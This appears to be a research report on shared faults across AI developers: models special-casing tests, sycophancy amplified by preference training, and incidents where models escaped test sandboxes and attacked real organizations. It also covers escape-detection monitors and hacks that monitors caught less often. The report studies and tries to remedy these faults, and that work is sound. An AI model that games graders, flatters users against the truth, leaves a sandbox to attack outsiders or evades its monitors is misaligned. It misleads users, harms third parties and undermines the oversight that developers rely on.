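Convergent training pressure is the better explanation for special-casing in general. There is an estimated 85% chance that the behavior would persist at most of the affected developers if they fixed any single item they share and retrained their models. The main reasons are that the shortcut is easy to find and that any grader that checks only visible test results will reward it. The experiments support this estimate, though the researchers deliberately made their environments hackable.

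It is still more likely than not that some shared collection or product has made the fault worse at two or more developers. So many companies use the same public code that at least one set of bad tests has probably reached several of them. Repairing those tests would be worthwhile even if it didn't remove the fault.

A removal experiment on one shared collection, run at two or more developers whose models still cheat often, is the missing evidence that would change the verdict most. If special-casing fell sharply at every developer and the likelihood ratio were 35, as in the earlier invented calculation, the probability of a common cause would rise from 15% to about 86%.

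## Sycophancy

Coding tasks come with tests, but most questions people ask a chat model can't be graded automatically, so developers rely on human judgments. People often like answers that agree with them. This makes sycophancy harder to diagnose than special-casing, because even if each developer collects judgments from its own raters and users, those people may all share this preference.

### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

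Suppose a user writes, "I have the flu, so I'm taking the antibiotics I had left over." One answer praises the plan, while another explains that flu is caused by a virus, which antibiotics don't treat. Raters compare many such pairs, and the developer uses their choices to train a *reward model*, which scores answers by how much raters would like them. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the assistant to write high-scoring answers, while limiting how far the assistant can drift from its starting point.

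Now suppose raters choose the agreeable wrong answer 55% of the time. The standard type of reward model, called Bradley-Terry, converts this into a difference in score of ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what training does with such a gap (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). In the ideal case, training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(*β* × score) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The number *β* is the strength of the optimization. With only two possible answers, this becomes

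odds of the agreeable answer after training = odds before × (0.55 / 0.45)^*β*

If the assistant starts out equally likely to give either answer, it ends up giving the agreeable one at these rates:

| Raters choose the agreeable wrong answer | *β* = 1 | *β* = 5 | *β* = 10 | *β* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% of the time | 45% | 27% | 12% | 2% |
| 55% of the time | 55% | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| 60% of the time | 60% | 88% | 98% | over 99.9% |

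At a strength of 1, the assistant matches the raters. At 20, it agrees with the user almost every time, although the raters were nearly evenly split. If raters slightly prefer the correction, the same process pushes the assistant toward correcting the user.

Training also has much less effect on questions where the model is already sure of the right answer. An assistant that initially gives the agreeable answer only 1% of the time would give it 7% of the time at a strength of 10 and 36% of the time at a strength of 20.

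Shapira and colleagues also measured how often real reward models favor agreeing with the user. In each question, the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, and a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers sampled several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others.

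An overall average can hide this split. If raters chose the agreeable answer 55% of the time on 35% of questions and 45% of the time on the rest, training at a strength of 10 would lower the overall rate of agreement from 50% to about 39% but raise it to 88% on the first group of questions.

### The 2023 study of five assistants

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested two assistants from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and one from Meta. They gave them four kinds of task:

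- commenting on a poem, argument or math solution that the user claimed to like or dislike;
- defending a correct answer after the user wrote, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?";
- answering a question to which the user had suggested an answer;
- analyzing a famous poem that the user had attributed to the wrong poet.

All five assistants were sycophantic, though to different degrees. When challenged, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When the user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27%. Llama 2 was affected the most and GPT-4 the least.

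To see whether human preferences were responsible, Sharma and colleagues analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers from a preference dataset Anthropic had published. GPT-4 labeled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature influenced the raters. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the strongest influences. No feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, so the 55% in the example above is realistic.

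The raters also favored truthful answers. In another test, on 266 common misconceptions, the reward model for Claude 2 scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually gave a higher score to a correction that explained the user's mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The sycophantic answers were unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked the best of 4,096 attempts at each.

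Training against this reward model had mixed effects. Claude 2 gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often over the course of reinforcement learning, but it was already sycophantic when that stage began. Sharma and colleagues concluded that human preferences were one of several causes.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

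The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before launch, and early users seemed to like the update. A few expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it.

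The ratings came from ChatGPT's own users, so OpenAI didn't need a shared vendor or dataset to get this result. These users were rating answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that such raters favor agreement more than independent raters do, because people with a mistaken belief tend to prefer answers that agree with it.

The episode doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings, however, because the same update also changed how the model used memory and added newer data, and the withdrawal reversed everything at once. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Retraining the model with every change except the ratings would have shown how much the ratings contributed.

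### Measurements across developers in 2025 and 2026

Sharma and colleagues mostly used questions with a right answer, but people also ask chat models for personal advice. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced ELEPHANT, a benchmark that measures how far a model goes to protect the user's self-image. They gave 3,027 requests for advice to eight models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral, and compared the answers with human-written ones.

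| Behavior | Average for the models | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Offers emotional reassurance | 76% | 22% |
| Uses hedged, indirect language | 87% | 20% |
| Suggests only ways of coping | 53% | 17% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 90% | 60% |

Some of these differences may not be sycophancy, because a model may have a more polite style than the people who answer strangers online. The later version, *ELEPHANT*, covers 11 models and adds a more convincing test, in which the same moral conflict is described from each party's side. In 48% of cases, the models told both parties that they were not in the wrong. A lenient moral outlook could explain excusing one party, but excusing both is hard to explain unless the answer depended on who was asking.

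In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility.

According to a chart in The Decoder, humans approved of the user's actions 39% of the time, and the models' rates were 38 to 55 percentage points higher, or 77% to 94%. The 49% figure is probably also in percentage points, since a 49% relative increase from 39% would reach only 58%.

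The models in this study differed much less than those in Gray Swan's test, whose cheating rates ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%. That would make sense if every developer faced similar pressure and few had resisted it. But the two studies measured different things, and the models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may have improved.

Sycophancy rankings of developers are unreliable. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the least sycophantic model in the first version of ELEPHANT, but an earlier benchmark of factual questions had ranked it the most sycophantic. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) counts five ways of defining and measuring sycophancy, and notes that researchers have not checked whether people perceive the models' answers as sycophantic.

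Measured sycophancy can also depend on how a tester accesses the model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares models' chat interfaces with their APIs, which programmers use. A developer can change the instructions in its chat product without retraining the model, as OpenAI did to reduce GPT-4o's sycophancy before it fully withdrew the update. A tester who compares one company's chat product with another's API could therefore mistake the effect of such instructions for a difference in training.

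In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied three proposed types of sycophancy in 948 situations. A program that read only the text identified the type correctly 57.8% of the time, but the three types were completely separable in the model's internal activity. Two developers' models could therefore flatter users in similar words through different internal processes.

Cheng, Yu and colleagues also looked for a source in three public preference datasets, using 1,404 requests for advice. The preferred answers contained more reassurance and more indirect language than the rejected ones. But they were no more likely to accept the user's framing or to suggest only ways of coping, so raters' preferences in these datasets don't readily explain those two behaviors.

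### Models before preference training

If preference training were the only cause of sycophancy, base models, which have only been pretrained, should not be sycophantic. The evidence conflicts. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that large base models agreed with users' stated opinions, and that training on human feedback neither increased nor removed this tendency. A year later, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of their tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy.

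Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that such studies measured different behaviors. They tested 13 saved versions of open models, from base model to release, on multiple-choice questions. In some tests, the question came with a claim such as "I think the answer is B", and in others, the user objected after the model answered.

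Every base model moved toward an answer that the prompt endorsed, and generally moved further when the endorsement came from a professor than from a stranger described as unreliable. Later training made these effects larger in most model families but rarely changed their order. Of 200 comparisons between a base model and its released descendant, 196 went in the same direction.

When the user objected only by expressing doubt, base models mostly kept their correct answers, giving up 20% or fewer at nearly every level of certainty. The released models gave up more than half of the answers they were unsure of and between 6% and 52% of those they were most sure of. When the user also named another answer, most released models gave up their own almost as often when they had been sure as when they had been unsure.

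This behavior appeared during supervised training on worked examples, before preference training. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3, but in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage. People or other models write the worked examples, so either could have introduced the behavior.

Yao and colleagues' distinction explains much but not all of the disagreement. They cite another 2026 study in which small base models abandoned their answers about half the time after a bare challenge. The results may differ because researchers have different ways of holding a conversation with a base model, which has no training as an assistant. Yao and colleagues also tested mainly models with seven or eight billion parameters, and only on questions answered with a single letter.

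### Whether the liking for agreement is a common cause

People's preference for agreement is a source of convergent pressure, although it appears to meet the definition of a common cause. It influences every developer's training, and sycophancy would probably decline everywhere if people stopped preferring agreeable answers. But the correction test requires something that someone can correct, such as a dataset. Nobody can replace the public's tastes, so each developer has to change how its own training responds to them.

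A particular dataset or group of raters can be a common cause. Suppose three developers train on one dataset whose raters chose the agreeable wrong answer 60% of the time because their instructions told them to reward friendliness. With a training strength of 5, the assistants give that kind of answer 88% of the time. The developers then replace the dataset with judgments from new raters without those instructions, who choose the agreeable answer 55% of the time. After retraining, the assistants' rate falls to 73%.

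The old dataset passes the correction test, because replacing it reduced the fault at all three developers. But it accounts for only 15 percentage points. Most of the excess over 50% comes from a preference that the new raters also have. If the new raters had also chosen the agreeable answer 60% of the time, replacing the dataset would not have reduced the fault.

An investigator can test whether a bias is peculiar to one group of raters by showing the same pairs of answers to people recruited and managed by someone else. Checking whether the original raters agree won't reveal the bias, because they may all share it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that shared working conditions can bias raters in the same direction.

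The evidence suggests that the preference for agreement is widespread. It appears in the judgments of Anthropic's raters, in public datasets from other sources and, according to OpenAI, in ratings from ChatGPT's users. A single badly managed group of raters is unlikely to explain all three. However, the three groups didn't judge the same answers, so these studies don't show whether the preference is equally strong in each. The preference also has limits, since people in Sharma and colleagues' study usually preferred a well-explained correction to a sycophantic answer.

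### Web text and other models' answers

Web text probably contributes to the deference that Yao and colleagues found in base models. People generally give a professor's claim more weight than a stranger's, and a model that learns to predict their writing could learn to do the same. Some of this deference is reasonable. Training on a different large collection of web pages probably wouldn't remove it, so it too looks like a result of convergent pressure.

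The case for a common cause is stronger when developers train on another model's answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) traced the sycophancy of OLMo 3, an open model, through its training. In the preference stage, OLMo 3 learned directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. In nearly half of the 260,000 pairs, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer, the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one, and no human rater compared them.

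Before this stage, OLMo 3 gave up a correct answer in 12% of conversations in which the user challenged it. Afterward, it did so in 32%. Blank and colleagues then trained new copies on the Qwen pairs alone. The rate was 35% with the original labels and 0.6% when they swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

The pairs looked harmless. An AI judge found agreement with the user in about 6% of both the preferred and the rejected answers. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false claim, it was the preferred one just 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible for sycophancy had no real effect. Qwen3-32B gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and OLMo 3 seems to have learned that difference from thousands of ordinary answers.

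This is close to a correction test at one developer. But swapping the labels is more drastic than replacing the source, because it also trains the model toward everything else the smaller model does. Pairs from two models that give in equally often would be a better comparison.

If several developers had used Qwen3-32B in this way, it would be a common cause. But they could also get the same result without sharing a model. Blank and colleagues trained 15 more copies on pairs of answers from various Qwen, OLMo and Llama models. The more sycophantic the source of the preferred answers was relative to the source of the rejected ones, the more sycophantic the copy became. Larger models tended to be more sycophantic than smaller ones. A developer that trains a model to prefer its own large model's answers to its small model's could therefore increase sycophancy by accident.

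### How likely each explanation is, and how to test it

Sycophancy has an estimated 90% chance of persisting at most of the affected developers if they corrected any single item they share and retrained. This is slightly higher than the estimate for special-casing because sycophancy has several sources of training pressure. If a developer replaced its raters, feedback from users, worked examples or answers from a larger model could still bring sycophancy back.

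People's liking for agreement is probably the largest of these pressures, though this is less certain (perhaps a two-in-three chance). OpenAI's account and the preference data support it, but OLMo 3 became much more sycophantic without human raters, and sycophancy appeared in Tülu 3 before preference training.

An experiment with separately gathered preferences would test both judgments. Five organizations that share no raters or instructions would each have raters compare pairs of answers to questions in which the user states a mistaken belief. A single model would write all the answers, so differences between source models couldn't introduce sycophancy. Each organization would prepare two datasets of equal size. In the first, one answer in each pair agrees with the user and the other corrects the mistake. In the second, both answers agree or both correct the mistake, so raters can't reward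 agreement. The experimenters would then train a copy of the same starting model on each of the ten datasets.

If human preferences create convergent pressure, sycophancy should rise with all five of the first datasets and stay about the same with the second. If it rises with only one or two of the first, those organizations' raters or instructions are the likely source. If it rises just as much with the second datasets, the preference for agreement is not the explanation, and the experimenters should look for another cause in the answers or the training method.

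## Choosing a remedy under each explanation

Developers usually have to act on a shared fault before they know its cause. On the estimates above, there is about a 15% chance that correcting one shared item would remove most special-casing, and about a 10% chance for sycophancy. Each diagnosis calls for a different repair:

| Diagnosis | Repair | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Correct or withdraw the shared item, tell every customer, and check models already trained on it | The supplier, then each customer |
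| Convergent training pressure | Change the graders, rewards and training that encourage the fault | Each developer, alone or under a common standard |
| Shared trigger with separate propensities | Both of the above | The supplier and each developer |

Suppose a vendor discovers that version 3 of its coding environment leaks the reference solutions. Withdrawing that version protects future training runs, but a model that has already learned to look for leaked solutions may keep doing so. Each customer needs to know whether and when it used version 3, so that it can compare its current model with the last checkpoint from before that date. If the training run is still going, the customer can return to that checkpoint, as Anthropic did when it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training. Each week the vendor delays its notice adds a week of training that a rollback would discard. For a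 model released months ago, extra training against the habit may be more practical.

If convergent pressure is the cause, there is no shared component to recall, so each developer has to find out which of its own graders reward the fault and change them. Competition can discourage developers from doing so. Suppose, with invented figures, that changing its objectives would cost a developer 5, including 3 in business lost to rivals whose models seem more helpful. The fault does 20 in harm, of which the developer bears 4 and outsiders bear the rest. If the developer acted alone, it would lose 5 to avoid a loss of 4. If a common standard made its rivals change too, it would keep the business worth 3, and the change would be worthwhile because it would cost only 2.

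Such a standard should probably specify a result, such as a maximum rate of special-casing on hidden tests, and let each developer choose how to reach it. If every developer adopted the same grader instead, a bug in it would become a new common cause of misbehavior.

The break-ins during Irregular's tests are an example of a shared trigger. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular's August 2026 account, argues that the episode reveals nothing notable about any particular model, because most leading models would have found the main target easy to exploit. But an easy target doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 attacked a company it had recognized as real, so the models need further training as well as a closed connection.

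### A decision with invented costs

The losses in this example are also invented: 1 for withdrawing the suspected item, 5 for changing the objectives at every developer, and 20 for leaving a fault unrepaired. Withdrawing the item achieves nothing if the cause is convergent pressure, but changing the objectives repairs half the harm even if the cause is a shared defect, because better graders stop rewarding some of the shortcuts that the defect makes possible.

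Let *p* be the probability of a common cause. The expected costs are:

- withdrawal alone: 1 + 20(1 − *p*)
- new objectives alone: 5 + 10*p*
- both: 6

| *p* | Withdrawal alone | New objectives alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 5.5 | 6 |
| 0.10 | 19 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.15 | 18 | 6.5 | 6 |
| 0.50 | 11 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 12.5 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 3 | 14 | 6 |

New objectives alone are best when *p* is below 0.1, both repairs are best between 0.1 and 0.75, and withdrawal alone is best above 0.75. Withdrawal takes so few resources that it is worth adding even when a common cause is unlikely. Skipping the new objectives saves 5 but risks losing 20, so it makes sense only when a common cause is very likely.

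With these values, the 15% estimate for special-casing falls within the range where doing both repairs is best, and the 10% estimate for sycophancy is exactly at its lower boundary. The range is wider for a more serious fault. If leaving the fault unrepaired meant a loss of 100, doing both would be best for any *p* between 0.02 and 0.95.

A test is worth running only if its result could change the decision. Suppose *p* is 0.5, so the developers would choose both repairs. They could train a clean model on the suspected item and see whether the fault appears. Using the earlier probabilities that it would appear (0.9 under a common cause and 0.6 under convergent pressure), *p* would rise to 0.6 if it did and fall to 0.2 if it didn't. Both values are still in the middle range, so the developers would choose both repairs either way, and the test isn't worth running for this decision.

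Removing the item and retraining is more informative. With the earlier figures of 0.7 and 0.02, the fault would shrink 36% of the time, raising *p* to 0.97. The developers could then use withdrawal alone, at an expected cost of about 1.6. Otherwise *p* would fall to 0.23, and they would still do both, at a cost of 6. The average cost is 0.36 × 1.6 + 0.64 × 6, or about 4.4, so the test is worth up to 1.6. With the 15% estimate for special-casing as the starting point, *p* would move to 0.86 or 0.05. Either result would change the decision, and the test would be worth about 0.7.

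The developers can also withdraw the item first, retrain, and change their objectives only if the fault persists. If the result settles the question, and waiting for it adds harm *d* whenever the cause is convergent pressure, the expected loss is 1 + (5 + *d*)(1 − *p*). When *p* is 50%, withdrawing first is better than doing both at once as long as *d* is below 5. When *p* is 15%, it is better only if *d* is below about 0.9, so developers who think convergent pressure is the likely cause shouldn't wait long.

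### Anthropic's freeze on its training environments

By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing RL environments faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide each case, and defects were accumulating faster than staff could fix them. In April, Anthropic began a month-long freeze on changes, during which the environments' builders tested and repaired them while other teams rebuilt the underlying software and the review process. Rewards and environments now have to meet a common specification, and every repaired environment had to be recertified before it could return to training.

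A review like this one, which flagged over 10% of the production environments, helps under either explanation because it can catch a bad grader whether the developer wrote it or bought it. But if the grader came from a vendor, other customers benefit only if the developer reports the defect.

Some flawed environments got past the freeze. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer, and that other flawed environments went undetected. It is now tightening the rules for dismissing a warning.

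It is also unclear how much the freeze improved the models. Anthropic considers its work on environments a major reason that its production models behave better than Hacker-Opus, which it deliberately trained on 80 hackable environments. That comparison shows how much harm training concentrated on bad environments can do. To measure the effect of the freeze, Anthropic would have to train two copies of a model, one on the environments as they stood in March and one on the repaired versions.

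After the July incidents, Anthropic also paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks and added a classifier to detect escape attempts. Anthropic had to modify the version of the classifier used in training, because a model that loses reward whenever a monitor catches it may learn to avoid the monitor.

### Rewarding a model for stopping

In the invented example earlier, the task was impossible, so the grader could reward only special-casing. Anthropic has built environments that reward the opposite behavior. It makes an ordinary task impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle, then rewards the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle.

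Anthropic left these environments out of the released Mythos 5. It had doubted the quality of the early versions and had weak evidence that they made the model lazy. The released model scored slightly worse on alignment than the version trained on the environments, but the difference was within the variation between earlier training runs. Its training also included a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions, so comparing the two models doesn't isolate the environments' effect.

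Anthropic's later comparison was cleaner because both models continued from the same checkpoint midway through RL, which averaged 5.2 for biased reasoning. The average fell by 2.4 points to 2.8 in a copy trained on a broader set of these environments, and by 1.1 points to 4.1 in the released model, which was trained without the extra environments.

The comparison uses one model per condition and 12 simulated scenarios. It also measures only biased reasoning, and Mythos 5's recklessness may need a different remedy. Encouragingly, the training still helped even though Anthropic never found the root cause, and a developer can change what it rewards without knowing where a habit came from.

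Anthropic no longer thinks these environments were particularly responsible for the laziness. A developer under competitive pressure can easily overestimate the downsides of a repair, because employees notice a less convenient model immediately, while the harm from leaving the problem unrepaired may take months to appear.

### Teaching principles without repairing the graders

Teaching a model good principles and leaving the graders alone would be simpler. Khursheed and colleagues tested this idea in their November 2026 study of gpt-oss-20b. They trained the model on synthetic documents about a written constitution, then on answers that followed it, and finally with RL in which an AI judge rewarded adherence. They included two arbitrary preferences in the constitution, for certain cheeses and for America, to check whether the training had worked. The trained copies almost always chose the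 listed cheese and the American company, which the original model rarely did.

But the copies still learned to hack coding tasks once RL rewarded it, and giving reasons for the constitution's rules made little difference.

The principles had more effect on tasks unlike the hackable environments. In one test, the prompt revealed a flawed grading rule, such as scoring a thank-you note by counting words like "grateful". After the same RL, the character-trained copies exploited such rules about half as often as the model without character training. Character training may limit how far a habit spreads, even if it can't prevent the habit where the grader rewards it.

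In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems. The original model's rate of harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The character-trained copies had reached 60% by then, and after 120 steps their rate was about the same as the original's. In 92% of the copies' harmful answers, the reasoning included an argument that the model's rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model. Rewarding a model for breaking rules it has learned may teach it to argue that they don't apply, a pattern similar to the biased reasoning in Mythos 5.

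AI monitors set to a 2% false-positive rate on honest runs also caught a smaller share of the character-trained copies' hacks on software repair tasks, apparently because those copies hacked on tasks where cheating is harder to spot.

These results come from a single model with 20 billion parameters, and every coding environment in its RL was hackable. Principles might survive better in a real training mix, where most environments are sound. The questions used to reward following the constitution were single exchanges, unlike long coding tasks. Khursheed and colleagues think longer, agentic tasks might work better, and Anthropic's alignment environments appear to be of that kind. For now, a developer should repair its graders first and treat character training as a supplement.

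### Rules for outside testers

After the break-ins, Anthropic asked every organization that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- Run tests in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default, and verify the configuration before every evaluation.
- Have the model look for ways out of the sandbox, under close supervision, before the real test begins.
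- Confirm that a solution to each challenge exists.
- State in every prompt which targets, actions and networks are permitted.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic in real time, and end any run that leaves the permitted scope.

Under the rules, testers should also write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access." The instruction still applies if someone misconfigures the network and leaves the connection open, whereas the statement becomes false, and a model may then conclude that the internet it can reach must be simulated.

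Most of the Claude models turned to outside systems after getting stuck, so checking that a challenge has a solution removes another part of the trigger. These rules don't change how inclined a model is to attack outsiders, but together they give it fewer occasions to do so.

Some of the rules conflict with how testers work. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, while Anthropic wants testers to spend time looking for escape routes first. Irregular also argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic. Anthropic allows exceptions, but wants to work out with the tester whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its scope.

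Irregular plans to document each test's setup with its customers and to recheck fictional company names before every run, since someone can register a matching domain at any time. It has also promised a white paper on best practices. A tester with four large customers would find one common standard easier to follow than four sets of rules.

### Seven weeks of disclosures

Four developers took seven weeks to disclose what Irregular describes as one problem. The first dates below come from Anthropic's account, as reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026).

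| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 23 | Anthropic finds suspicious transcripts and halts its cybersecurity tests |
| July 24 | Anthropic identifies three incidents |
| July 27 | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the affected organizations it can reach |
| Late July | Irregular tells the relevant developers |
| July 30 | Anthropic discloses the incidents publicly |
| By August 5 | OpenAI discloses its case |
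| By August 7 | Meta confirms its case |
| By September 19 | Google confirms its case |

The developers learned of the problem within days, if Irregular's account is right, but the public had to wait much longer. Irregular wrote in August that it had timed its report to follow public comments from all relevant customers, but Google didn't confirm its involvement until September. Irregular wouldn't tell Martin in early August whether other clients were affected, so for about six weeks outsiders couldn't tell whether the problem was limited to three developers.

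This kind of delay makes diagnosis harder. Someone who read the announcements as they appeared could have counted several independent failures and concluded that the models themselves had a widespread fault. Constantin notes that people had discussed the cases for months as separate breakouts.

Disclosure also helps other companies find their own incidents. Anthropic reviewed its test runs because OpenAI had revealed the Hugging Face attack, and that review led it to alert Irregular. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said the company corrected the error the same day. But the error had existed for months before anyone noticed it.

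Irregular waited out of respect for its customers' own disclosure processes. That is a fair reason to withhold names and technical details, but Irregular could have announced earlier that a defect had affected more than three customers. An expert quoted by The Record also criticized the report Irregular did publish. He objected that it gave no dates, named no one responsible for the fixes and gave no criteria for checking them, and said that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader."

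### Notice clauses in testing contracts

Testing contracts usually require a vendor to report incidents in the customer's own test, so a vendor that finds a defect while testing one company's model may have no duty to tell anyone else. The SC Media column that recommends a dated record for every test also proposes two contract terms to close this gap.

The first term would require the vendor to notify a customer of any material defect in a configuration, harness or shared service that the customer's runs used, even if the vendor discovered it during someone else's test. The notice would list the affected runs and their dates, the control that failed, any outside network activity, and which evidence the vendor had and hadn't yet examined. The second term would let a customer ask the vendor to check the customer's past runs against the faulty configuration. This would especially help smaller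 customers, who can't count on the direct answers that large developers get.

Both terms depend on the vendor keeping records from the start. Logs expire, and the staff who run a test may not know which version of the harness it used, so a customer that asks months later may find that nobody knows the answer.

The same terms would suit contracts for training environments. The notice would have to give the environment's version and the dates when the vendor delivered and corrected it, so that the customer could find the last unaffected checkpoint. It would also have to describe the defect precisely enough for the customer to test whether its model had learned to exploit it.

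### Legal and commercial limits on sharing

A vendor's notice to its own customers probably raises few antitrust problems, because competitors don't have to exchange anything. The obstacles are mainly commercial. A vendor that admits a defect may lose business and face claims for damages, and naming the buyers of an environment can reveal their training plans. None of the companies answered Martin's question about whether organizations affected by the break-ins were considering legal action.

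Antitrust law matters more when rival developers compare their training or agree on a standard. Lawfare argues that even a perceived risk of enforcement can deter cautious companies from cooperating on safety. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* notes that in 2024 US agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and that formal opinions on a specific plan often take months. Its writers helped shape a bill that would provide an exemption, so they have an interest in stressing the problem.

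Several current and former officials doubt that AI companies need an antitrust exemption to cooperate on safety. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Jonathan Kanter, the former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety, and the division's current head offered to meet any leading developer with a concern. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, suspects that AI companies want an exemption to protect themselves from new competitors. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*, OpenAI's policy chief said in September that the company needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google.

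The legal risk of cooperation depends on what the companies do together. Telling a rival that a particular grader accepts hard-coded answers resembles the sharing of technical cybersecurity warnings that US agencies endorsed in 2014. Agreeing to delay a model until every company has repaired its graders is much riskier. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output, and that companies must also consider trade secrets and liability.

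The leading developers already have a channel for technical warnings in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. They use it to share information about attempts to distill their models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). But no startups belong to the Forum, and newer AI labs are the main buyers of Mercor's ready-made datasets. Warnings sent through the Forum would therefore miss many of the companies most likely to have trained on the same flawed environment.

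The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), the bill Just Security's writers support, would protect companies that share information in good faith about six kinds of AI security risk. Recipients would need internal controls to prevent other uses of the information. Companies could also agree to limit training or delay a release if they first notified the Justice Department in writing. In September, TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* called the chances of legislative progress in 2026 slim.

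Even if it passed, the bill would cover the three faults unevenly. One of the six risks it lists is AI that substantially reduces people's ability to oversee, evaluate or control it. The break-ins would probably qualify, and special-casing might if it made a developer's own tests unreliable. Sycophancy doesn't fit any of the six well. The bill's protection for exchanging information doesn't extend to boycotts. Developers could warn one another about a vendor's flawed environment, but each would have to decide for itself whether to stop buying from that vendor.
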